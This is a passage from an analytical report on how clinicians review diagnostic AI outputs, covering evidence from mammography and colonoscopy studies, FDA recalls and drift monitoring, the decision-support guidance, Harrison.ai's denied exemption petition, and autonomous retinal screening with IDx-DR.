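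Lehman and colleagues still found no benefit when they left out each radiologist's first year with the software, so inexperience probably does not explain the result. Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with it. At those odds, a radiologist who finds 87 percent of cancers unaided would find about 78 percent with the software. The estimate is uncertain, though, and these radiologists typically used the software for more than 90 percent of mammograms, so the few they read without it may have been unusual.

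The older programs put up to four marks on an average screening mammogram, and Fenton and colleagues cite an estimate of nearly 2,000 false marks for every mark on a cancer. Radiologists had good reason to dismiss almost all of them. Current programs are much more selective because they learn from large collections of images and can score the whole examination, so they can reserve alerts for the most suspicious cases. The old results are therefore a poor guide to how new products will perform, but they show that promising results on test cases can disappear in practice.

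### Breast screening in Germany

The largest study of newer software in routine screening is PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) compared women whose mammograms were read with a program called Vara MG with women whose mammograms were read without it. Two radiologists read each examination, and each could choose whether to use the program. The AI group consisted of women for whom at least one radiologist used it.

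The program tagged 57 percent of examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5 percent that it rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read these without a mark or warning. An alert showing the suspicious area appeared only if the radiologist judged the examination unsuspicious, and the radiologist then either changed the decision or kept it.

| | With AI | Without AI |
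|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, radiologists found 17.6 percent more cancers with AI (95 percent confidence interval, 5.7 to 30.8) and recalled slightly fewer women. The adjustment was necessary because radiologists had not chosen at random when to use the program. Some used Vara's viewer to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this partly because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images of an examination together, a feature that helps with suspicious cases.

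Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. The new analysis adjusted for which radiologists read each examination and whether the program had tagged it as normal, and it gave most weight to radiologists who worked both with and without AI. Before adjustment, the AI group had 16 percent more recalls than the control group, so the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on the adjustment being right.

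To check for bias, the researchers applied the same method to a comparison in which AI could have had no effect. The difference was only 0.8 percent, but the confidence interval ran from 9.9 percent fewer cancers to 11.6 percent more, so a sizeable bias is still possible. Some of the researchers work for Vara. The increase in detection is easier to believe because the randomised MASAI trial also found one.

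### What the German radiologists did with the output

PRAIM recorded how radiologists responded when the program's assessment differed from theirs. The safety net produced these results among the 260,739 women in the AI group.

| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Program rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist judged it unsuspicious and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
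| Woman was recalled | 541 |
| Woman had cancer | 204 |

Radiologists found 204 cancers through the alerts, about one for every 11 alerts they saw. A second radiologist also read every examination and might have caught some of these cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues probably go too far when they write that the 204 would otherwise have been missed.

The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer. If 1 percent did, the radiologists wrongly dismissed about 12 of 216 correct alerts, a harmful override rate of 6 percent. If 10 percent did, the rate was 36 percent. The researchers plan two to three years of follow-up to find out, and to count the cancers that appeared between screenings.

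The normal tags can be used to test for the opposite error. The program also assessed the control group's mammograms, so the published counts show how many cancers radiologists found in each group among the examinations it classified as normal.

| Examinations the program tagged as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (12.3 per 1,000) | 1,162 (10.8 per 1,000) |
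| Cancers found | 20 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 (0.23 per 1,000) |

Radiologists in the AI group found cancer in these examinations about half as often, although they recalled slightly more women. Automation bias could produce this pattern if the tag led radiologists to search less carefully. The difference is of borderline statistical significance (the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.31 to 1.00). Selection could also explain it, because a radiologist who noticed something odd in an examination tagged as normal might have opened it in the usual software, which could have moved that cancer into the control group.

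Radiologists using the program spent a median of 16 seconds on each tagged examination, compared with 30 seconds on examinations that had neither a tag nor an alert. Some of that difference is reasonable, because a clearly normal mammogram takes less time to read. At the mean of 39 seconds per tagged examination, a radiologist would still spend about 84 hours reading them for every cancer found among them.

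Checking the tagged examinations added only 20 cancers to the total, and radiologists recalled 1,885 women who did not have the disease. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15 percent lower. However, the radiologists already knew about the tags, and more careful readers might have found more cancers.

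### Colonoscopy after months with AI

Clinicians can correct software only if they keep the skill to find what it misses. In late 2021, doctors at four centres in Poland began using computer-aided detection (CADe) software for colonoscopy. The equipment switched the software on or off by date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

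The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 patients to 22.4 percent of 648. The 95 percent confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on the software become less focused and motivated when it is off.

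But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking for polyps, and the study had no data on how long they took. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but patients from the waiting list may have differed in other ways. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

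The results with AI make the decline harder to interpret. After the software arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which was also lower than the 28.4 percent they had found before it was introduced. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed, either of which would have lowered detection rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead argue that doctors' unaided performance had declined, and that some of the benefit in randomised trials might come from comparing AI with doctors whom AI had already made worse. The study had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used the software, which could have helped settle the question.

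The decline also may not have involved the most dangerous growths. Doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and after the change (0.062 and 0.063), but these growths were too rare to rule out a meaningful drop.

Later studies have not reproduced the loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors in Norway before and while they used the software, and after the researchers took it away (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

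| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for patient characteristics, neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a relative decline as large as the Polish one but is compatible with a drop of about 5 percentage points. The Norwegian measure also omits the smallest polyps, which made up most of the extra adenomas that doctors found with AI in trials.

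Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested the Norwegian doctors when they no longer had the software, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A temporary loss of attention could therefore appear in the Polish data but disappear before the Norwegian test.

A Japanese hospital allowed a closer comparison because it installed the software in only half of its examination rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that unaided detection did not decline over three years. But doctors may have improved with practice over that time, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the software. Together, the three studies do not establish that AI erodes doctors' skill, or show whether doctors become less attentive during the months when they use it regularly.

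### Adverse-event reports and recalls

FDA also collects reports of device malfunctions and harm to patients. It received at least 1,401 reports about AI devices between 2021 and October 2025, according to Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026). Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes reports alleging that a heart monitor overlooked abnormal heartbeats and that an ultrasound device misidentified parts of a fetus.

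The total is a poor measure of how often AI misleads doctors. FDA warns that the reports often lack detail and cannot by themselves establish blame. Some concern products that do not diagnose disease, such as TruDi, which guides surgeons' instruments. Two devices also accounted for most of the reports in a review of about 950 AI devices by Babic and colleagues, according to StarFish Medical, a company that designs medical devices.

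Recalls show more clearly the faults that a maker can identify and fix. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices that FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6 percent, had a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these, according to TechTarget. The next most common cause was a delay or loss of function, and about 43 percent of recalls came within a year of authorisation, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

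These figures also need careful interpretation. A recall can mean anything from a software update to removal from the market, as Healthcare Brew (2025) explains, and a single fault can lead to several recall numbers. The US health department told Healthcare Brew that it could not confirm the study's figures.

Recalls may partly reflect the quality of the evidence available before a device is sold. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) found that recalls were more likely among devices with no information on supporting clinical studies. The estimated recall rate was also about three times as high for devices with reports of incorrect use as for those without, but the estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no difference.

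As with the skin cancer aids, a missed cancer is unlikely to appear in either source unless someone traces it to the software. Even then, the miss may not count as a malfunction. StarFish Medical notes that if a device is supposed to detect 85 percent of cancers, one missed cancer does not show that anything is wrong with it.

Lunit's software for 3D mammograms misses 8.9 percent of cancers at its default threshold. If radiologists used it to screen a million women, of whom 6,000 had cancer, it would fail to mark more than 500 of the cancers while working as its public summary describes. Those missed cancers would equal over a third of the number of reports FDA received about all AI devices in nearly five years.

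Clinician review makes such errors even less visible. The radiologist signs the report, so a hospital that investigates a missed cancer may treat it as the radiologist's mistake and never look at the software's output. When the radiologist does correct the software, the patient is unharmed and nobody has much reason to report the error. The database therefore omits most of the errors that clinicians accept and most of those they catch, so it cannot be used to estimate the correction rate.

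### Drift and the cost of monitoring

A device's accuracy can change after a hospital installs it, even if the algorithm stays the same. New scanners, different patients or changes in how staff take images can cause this change, known as drift. Drift, like an update to the algorithm, can make a radiologist's past experience with the software misleading.

Researchers saw such a shift when they moved Google's mammography software from old images to live screening in the UK's National Health Service. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that on 115,973 past mammograms, the software detected 54.1 percent of cancers and the first human reader detected 43.7 percent. Both figures are low partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared long after the screening.

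They then ran the software on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. Its outputs were distributed differently from those on the old images, so the threshold for calling a mammogram suspicious needed to be reset. If radiologists had used the software with the old threshold, it would have produced a different mix of false alarms and missed cancers than the earlier results suggested.

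The simplest way for a hospital to watch for drift is to track the share of examinations the software flags. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 women a year and the software normally flags 10 percent of them. The hospital would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 12 percent after about 1,900 examinations, or ten weeks. But it could not tell from the rise alone whether the software had become less accurate or the patients had changed.

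Measuring accuracy takes much longer. To have the same chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90 to 80 percent, the hospital would need results from about 85 women with cancer. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women screened, that would take 17 months, plus the time for missed cancers to be diagnosed. A clinic that screens 2,000 women a year would need seven years.

Hospitals can quickly track how often radiologists agree with the software, but rising agreement could mean either that the software has improved or that radiologists are checking it less. Recording radiologists' decisions before and after they see the output, as recommended for thyroid software, would help to distinguish the two. PRAIM did this whenever the safety net raised an alert. A hospital could also hide the output on randomly chosen days, as the Polish centres did, and compare how many cancers radiologists find with and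 without it among examinations that the software marks as normal.

Of the five device regulations compared earlier, only the one for skin cancer aids requires surveillance after sale, and FDA can waive that requirement. In September 2025, FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift. The American Hospital Association replied that many hospitals, especially small and rural ones, lack the staff and money to monitor AI tools, and it wanted makers to do more of the monitoring.

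The numbers support the hospitals' position, since even with a generous budget a small clinic could not measure its software's sensitivity in a reasonable time. A maker can combine data from many sites. Vara monitored its program's output live throughout PRAIM and updated the underlying AI models three times during the study. But a maker usually does not know which patients later developed cancer, so it needs hospitals or cancer registries to supply the diagnoses. The maker also has a commercial interest in the results.

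Fenton and Lehman avoided that conflict by using a publicly funded network that links mammography records to cancer registries. Their data showed whether radiologists had the older software available, but not what it had marked or which marks the radiologists dismissed. Lehman and colleagues did not publish their results until the software had been on the market for 17 years.

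## Proposals to let clinician review stand in for premarket review

Errors in diagnostic software are hard to find once hospitals are using it, which makes FDA's review before sale more important. Still, in 2016 Congress treated a clinician's ability to check the output as a reason to waive that review for some programs that make recommendations from medical records. A software maker sought an exemption for radiology software on the same grounds, but FDA refused in April 2026, partly because a radiologist reading a scan often cannot know whether the output is right.

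### Decision-support software outside the device rules

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Excluded software needs no clearance and has no special controls to meet. FDA (2026) explains how it applies the exclusion in guidance issued on January 6, 2026 and corrected on January 29. To be excluded, a program must meet all four criteria in the table. The last column shows how FDA judged one of its examples, software that highlights abnormalities in an image and assesses how severe they are.

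| Criterion | What the law requires | FDA's image software example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from sensors | Fails |
| Information | It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as diagnoses, test results or clinical guidelines | Fails |
| Recommendation | It supports a health professional or gives the professional recommendations | Fails, because it gives a specific diagnostic output |
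| Independent review | It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional need not rely primarily on it | Not mentioned |

FDA tells readers to assume that an example meets any criterion it does not mention. The image software is therefore a device even if a radiologist can independently review the basis for its output. Software that analyses heart tracings, such as Viz HCM, also fails the input criterion.

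Separating images from records has some logic. When a program recommends a drug, a doctor can read the same blood results and guidelines and follow the reasoning from them to the recommendation. A radiologist can look at the same mammogram as the software but usually cannot follow how the software got from the pixels to a mark.

A small difference in what a program does can sometimes determine whether FDA regulates it, though. FDA does not intend to regulate a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a recommended diagnosis, but the same program is a device if it also finds the abnormalities in the image. FDA also counts a summary of output from CAD (computer-aided detection or diagnosis) software, such as the number of marks on a scan, as medical information. An unregulated program could therefore base a recommendation on a regulated program's false marks,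 and a doctor who checked the recommendation might not go back to the scan.

### What FDA changed in January 2026

*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that FDA revised the guidance without asking for public comment. The largest change concerns programs that give one answer. Under the 2022 version, software was a device if it offered a single answer instead of a list of options, or if it gave a risk score for a disease. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the program otherwise meets the criteria.

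One of FDA's examples of software that can avoid review is a program that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and blood test results. FDA would still regulate the same program if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that FDA does not say how far ahead a program must predict to avoid review.

Showing clinicians a list of options instead of a single answer gives them more responsibility, because they have to choose between the options. They can accept a single answer without considering any alternative.

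FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the independent-review criterion. The guidance describes this bias as including both following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. FDA reasons that the bias increases in urgent situations because the clinician has too little time to consider other information. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the criterion, so an alarm for stroke or sepsis is a device even if it uses only ordinary medical records.

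According to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, FDA has not changed its overall approach to urgent decisions and still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, criticises FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 aeronautics article.

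FDA could have cited much better evidence, since several experiments have shown that wrong AI advice misleads clinicians. There is less evidence on time pressure, and having enough time doesn't guarantee a good review. The physicians in the Pakistani trial were not rushed, but planted errors still misled some of them.

For non-urgent decisions, FDA recommends that makers disclose the program's inputs, how they developed and tested the algorithm, and any gaps in the patient's data. In one example, a program analyses a patient's records, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. FDA classes it as a device because the maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, the independence of the test data or the variables that drove each recommendation. In principle, the maker could remove the program from regulation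 by disclosing this information, without making the program more accurate.

The exclusion thus depends on whether a clinician could review the basis for a recommendation, not on how often clinicians catch a wrong one. FDA says only that some developers may need to do usability testing. Clinicians who can review the basis may still miss errors. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment with citations, physicians could check an AI's sources but often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

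### Harrison.ai's petition

Makers of image software cannot use this exclusion, but FDA can exempt a class II device type from 510(k) review if it finds the review unnecessary to assure safety and effectiveness. In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, FDA proposed such an exemption for AI and CAD software. The Biden administration dropped the plan, according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*.

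Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes radiology software, petitioned FDA for a similar exemption in October 2025. The exemption would let a maker with one relevant 510(k) clearance sell further CADe, CADx, CADe/x and CADt products without obtaining another. Under the terms in FDA's notice, new CADt software would require an earlier CADt clearance, but a clearance for any one of the other three types would cover all three. For example, a company with clearance for software that detects fractures could then sell software that assesses whether a breast lump looks malignant.

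In return, makers would accept new duties, which the American College of Radiology (2026) summarised in its comment to FDA. They would have to monitor performance after sale, make results exportable and provide the instructions for use inside the software. They could supply the device only to sites that trained staff on it and whose main users could interpret images without it. All existing special controls would still apply.

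The argument for the petition is mainly about access. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* (2026), Harrison.ai cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and says that AI assists with only about 1 percent of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. In rural areas, a chest X-ray taken at night may wait a long time for a radiologist. Software that checks it for more than 100 findings could flag disease that would otherwise go unnoticed. Slow premarket review can therefore harm patients too. Harrison.ai does not estimate how many, and it would profit from a faster route.

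Reader studies are a large part of the burden. Fujifilm's study of a single finding, lung nodules, took 9,000 readings. Separate studies of that size for 100 findings would take 900,000 readings, although one scan can often test several findings. Quibim, another software maker, told FDA that the current rules lead companies to seek clearances for single findings, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. Lunit argued that requiring experienced makers to repeat the process for every minor update or new type of lesion adds little safety.

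FDA clears some broader products. Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*, reports that in September 2026 FDA gave 510(k) clearance to triage software covering ten conditions, including appendicitis. But the regulation for triage software does not require a reader study, so this clearance is weak evidence that a maker could easily bring an equally broad diagnostic product to market.

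Under the petition, makers of CADe/x would still have had to show that readers do better with the software, but FDA would not have checked the evidence before sale. After the denial, Harrison.ai argued that standalone tests could replace reader studies because clinicians "routinely verify and contextualize AI recommendations". The American College of Radiology had similarly suggested that reader studies might matter less if FDA required the main users to be able to interpret images independently.

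This reasoning is circular because it assumes that clinicians handle the software well in order to skip the reader study, which is the main premarket test of how well they handle it. Professional qualifications do not guarantee good review. Guo and colleagues' pathologists were qualified, yet their review made an accurate AI's results worse, which a standalone test of the AI would not have shown.

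### Responses from radiologists, researchers and industry

FDA received more than 45 comments, and most opposed the petition, according to AuntMinnie. The American College of Radiology reported its members' concerns and made ten recommendations in case FDA decided to grant a modified version, but it did not ask FDA to reject the petition outright.

Many of the concerns were about who would check the software. Members feared that the exemption would move responsibility for safety from FDA and the makers to hospitals and radiologists, who receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring software. Large institutions might be able to do this work, but most practices would have to trust the maker. The College also warned that a company might seek an easy clearance only to qualify for the exemption for a more difficult product.

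The College's recommendations included requiring an earlier clearance for the same device type and a similar kind of scan. It also recommended a public summary for each exempt product, since these products would no longer have a 510(k) summary, and mandatory manufacturer participation in an independent national registry that tracks performance. The College runs such a registry, so it has an interest in that last proposal.

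The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) opposed the petition. In its comment, RSNA (2026) warned that radiology AI can fail silently, by missing a finding or putting a scan in the wrong place in the queue. It argued that success with one product does not guarantee success with the next, because images, patients and diseases differ. It wanted FDA to make PCCPs mandatory and to let both radiologists and manufacturers report performance problems directly.

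In its *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026), the National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit think tank, argued that radiologists had widely adopted older mammography software before there was good evidence that it helped patients. It wanted any exemption to cover only clearly low-risk tools.

Companies were divided over the petition. Lunit and Quibim supported it, though Quibim's support depended on stronger safeguards. Companies that already had clearances stood to gain an advantage over newcomers, and Lunit listed keeping out "unproven manufacturers" as a benefit. RevealDx asked FDA to reject the petition entirely, although it had a cleared product. It argued that diagnostic software should not receive such leeway and that monitoring after sale was not well established.

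### Whether radiologists would notice a harmful change

FDA generally considers four factors, which it first set out in 1998, when deciding whether to exempt a class II device from 510(k) review.

| Factor in favour of exemption | Objection to applying it here |
|---|---|
| The device has no significant history of false or misleading claims or of inherent risks | National Center for Health Research: voluntary reporting often makes the history impossible to know |
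| The characteristics it needs for safe and effective performance are well established | National Center for Health Research: a new product may work less well than earlier ones |
| Users will readily detect harmful changes before they cause harm, or changes will not materially increase the risk of injury, wrong diagnosis or ineffective treatment | AuntMinnie, reporting FDA's letter: users may not know the patient's true condition in time |
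| Changes are unlikely to alter the device's class | National Center for Health Research: the factor is inappropriate for these devices |

Human review is most relevant to whether users would detect a harmful change. This is easy to judge for a viewing monitor, because a radiologist would see the screen grow dim. Harrison.ai claimed in its petition that radiologists would also detect harmful changes in CAD software, by looking at the images or through routine testing.

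FDA rejected the claim in its denial letter of April 1, 2026. According to AuntMinnie, FDA reasoned that an output could lead to a misdiagnosis before anyone could compare it with the patient's true condition. In breast screening, imaging often cannot settle whether a woman has cancer, so a physician may need a biopsy to know whether the software's mark was right. The National Center for Health Research similarly called visual examination "obviously not relevant" to these devices, and thought routine testing could reveal a problem only after it had harmed too many patients.

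Harrison.ai's claim is more plausible for some changes than for others. Suppose a clinic screens 2,000 women a year, 12 of whom have breast cancer, using software with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. If specificity fell to 80 percent, false marks would rise from about four a week to about eight. Radiologists would probably notice the extra marks, even if they could not immediately identify the cause.

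If sensitivity fell to 80 percent instead, the software would leave about two cancers unmarked each year rather than one. The radiologists might find the additional cancer themselves, or they might miss it and learn of it a year or two later. Either way, they could not conclude from one more unmarked cancer that the software had become worse. Users are therefore least likely to detect a fall in sensitivity, which is the change most likely to lead to deaths.

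The American College of Radiology told FDA that radiologists rarely report disagreeing with the software about a single finding, because the disagreement seldom seems serious enough to interrupt their work. They usually record a conclusion and go on to the next case, so nobody compiles the disagreements that might reveal a pattern.

### FDA's other reasons

By law, a petition of this kind is granted automatically if FDA does not respond within 180 days of receiving it. For Harrison.ai's petition, that deadline would have been around April 20. FDA argued that the exemption would be against the public interest and that the agency had no legal power to grant it, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *This Week at FDA*.

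AuntMinnie reports that FDA also disputed the value of an earlier clearance. A company that has cleared one product may not have the skills to develop another, and may not have developed the first one itself. Testing whether software finds abnormalities also takes different methods from testing whether it correctly judges one a radiologist has already found. The petition would have let makers decide how much monitoring their products needed and given FDA no way to evaluate their plans.

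To support its case, FDA noted that over several years it had put on hold, during review, every 510(k) it eventually cleared under one CAD product code. AuntMinnie says the reasons in each case included problems with the methods or results of performance testing, while Harrison.ai, citing the same letter, says this was true in most cases. Many of the makers already had an authorisation for another CAD product.

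The observation suggests that experience does not reliably produce an adequate submission, but it does not show that the products were unsafe. A hold pauses the review while the maker answers FDA's questions, and the answer may be a new analysis of existing data. Harrison.ai sees the holds as a sign that FDA's expectations need a closer look. Deciding between these readings would require knowing how often the holds led makers to change an algorithm, correct a label or withdraw a claim. Harrison.ai says that FDA does not systematically track when makers remove findings or narrow a product's use in response to its feedback. FDA could help settle the dispute by tracking these changes.

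FDA suggested PCCPs as another way to achieve some of the petition's aims. Harrison.ai replied that PCCPs would not solve its main problem, which is the evidence FDA requires for software that covers many findings.

### What the denial says about human review

In its denial, FDA rejected the claim that radiologists can be relied on to notice harmful changes in CAD software before patients suffer, but not the assumption behind adjunctive use that a radiologist's judgement makes the software's errors less dangerous. The products stay in class II with the same special controls, and FDA still clears them for use alongside a clinician's own interpretation.

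These positions are compatible because a radiologist can improve on the software's output without knowing which outputs were wrong. Radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial were usually right to dismiss the software's highest-risk flags, but they could not have known on the day of the reading which dismissals were mistakes. Their judgement protected many women from an unnecessary recall, but it did not measure the software's accuracy.

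AuntMinnie's account of the letter includes no estimate of how often radiologists correct wrong outputs. FDA's denial weakens any assumption that the correction rate must be high, because if radiologists sometimes need a biopsy to know whether a mark is right, looking at the image again will not expose every error. The denial is not evidence that the rate is low, since FDA's argument concerns what radiologists can know when they read the image.

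In its order on skin cancer aids, which took effect in the same month as the denial, FDA used the physician's role as a reason to move the devices to class II, but it kept 510(k) review and required evidence that physicians do better with the device. Across the two decisions, FDA treated clinician review as a reason for lighter regulation, but not as a substitute for its own check of the evidence.

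FDA may have to revisit that balance for generative AI, which can produce text such as a draft report. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess and monitor devices that use it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports FDA's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Under that approach, a maker could argue for lighter requirements by having a clinician review the output before it affects the patient. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want makers to be responsible for safety and performance, and argue that makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

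## Diagnostic AI that acts without clinician confirmation

FDA has allowed class II software to diagnose disease without a clinician's confirmation since April 2018. One such product, IDx-DR, checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and reports whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. Nobody at the primary care clinic using it has to interpret the photographs. Instead of clinician review, FDA relied on a trial in ordinary clinics, limits on which patients the software may test, and referral for anyone it flags.

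21 CFR 886.1100 lists six special controls for this type of device, none of which requires a clinician to confirm the result. FDA cleared a competitor, EyeArt, under the same regulation in August 2020, according to the clearance letter that Innolitics reproduces. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of another autonomous system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients.

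### How IDx-DR works

A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks whether the images are good enough. If they still fail after three attempts, the staff member widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries again. A second algorithm looks for signs such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines them to report either that the patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy or that the software did not detect it.

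Many primary care doctors would review this result poorly. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, note that these doctors may not feel comfortable evaluating a retina. In the error formula, a doctor who cannot read the photographs has a correction rate near zero, so overruling even a few correct results would make the test less accurate.

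An eye specialist could review the photographs remotely, but many patients get no eye examination. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended.

### The pivotal trial

The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at 10 US primary care sites in 2017. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. At the same visit, a certified photographer took 3D photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina as the operators' photographs, along with a cross-sectional scan of the retina. Experts at a reading centre graded the photographer's images without seeing the software's result, and their grades served as the reference standard.

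IDx, the maker, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the algorithm before the trial and denied IDx access to it until the data were final. The table gives the main results for the 819 participants who had both a software result and an expert grade.

| | Result | 95% confidence interval | Level the trial had to exceed | Planned target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 75% | 85% |
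| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

Abràmoff and colleagues call the planned targets "superiority endpoints" and say that the software exceeded them. The measured results did, but the statistical test used the lower levels. The confidence interval for sensitivity extends below the 85 percent target, so the trial established only that sensitivity was above 75 percent. For specificity, the whole interval is above the target.

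The software missed 25 of 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy. Most of the patients it missed had less advanced disease, but it also missed 4 of 51 patients with sight-threatening disease when the definition included swelling visible only on the cross-sectional scan. Another 40 participants had no expert grade. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent, still above the level the trial had to exceed.

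The researchers recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough cases. Of the 500 participants enrolled without this selection, 97 (19.4 percent) had the disease. At that rate, software with the reported accuracy would find about 169 of the 194 cases in 1,000 patients, miss 25, and refer 75 people unnecessarily. About 1 in 30 patients with a negative result would have the disease.

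Ophthalmologists might not do better than IDx-DR. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly detected 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases by the same grading scale. These results suggest that specialist review does not guarantee detection, but they do not prove that IDx-DR is better than a specialist, because the studies involved different patients.

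The trial tested the device much as clinics would use it, with inexperienced operators and a locked algorithm. But clinic staff never saw the disease results, so the trial did not test whether doctors would refer the patients the software flagged, or whether those patients would go.

### What takes the clinician's place

Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces FDA's decision summary, which lists three risks: false positives, false negatives, and operators failing to provide adequate images. The summary does not list overreliance, because the device is meant for clinics that rely on its result. The table compares the controls for these risks with those for skin cancer aids, which only trained physicians may use, and only as an adjunct.

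| | Skin cancer aids (878.1820) | Retinal software (886.1100) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the software | Standalone test with a 90 percent sensitivity target | Clinical test under expected conditions of use, with no minimum |
| Clinicians with and without the device | Must do better with it | No test required |
| Effect of the user | Human factors testing on safe use | Tests of how results vary with the user and camera, and of whether training works |
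| Training | Label describes any training needed | Maker must provide training in taking images |
| Main warning on the label | Not a standalone diagnostic | A screening diagnosis only, so the patient needs advice to get follow-up care |
| Surveillance after sale | Yes, unless FDA finds it unnecessary | No |

Under the retinal regulation, the human task is taking images rather than interpreting them. IDx's human factors study therefore tested whether newly trained operators could get four usable photographs from at least 80 percent of patients, and they did so for 96 percent. Operators' success is easier to measure than whether a dermatologist will resist a convincing wrong answer, because the software immediately reports inadequate photographs.

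The regulation also avoids a weakness in the evidence for adjunctive devices. When nobody reviews an output, standalone performance is the accuracy of the diagnosis the patient receives, so FDA did not have to estimate how often clinicians would correct IDx-DR's errors. The absence of surveillance is harder to defend, because no clinician reviews the outputs if the algorithm becomes less accurate.

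The software's task is easier because only certain patients are eligible. The label covers adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and no visual symptoms. The trial excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters. The label also restricts the software to one camera, the Topcon NW400.

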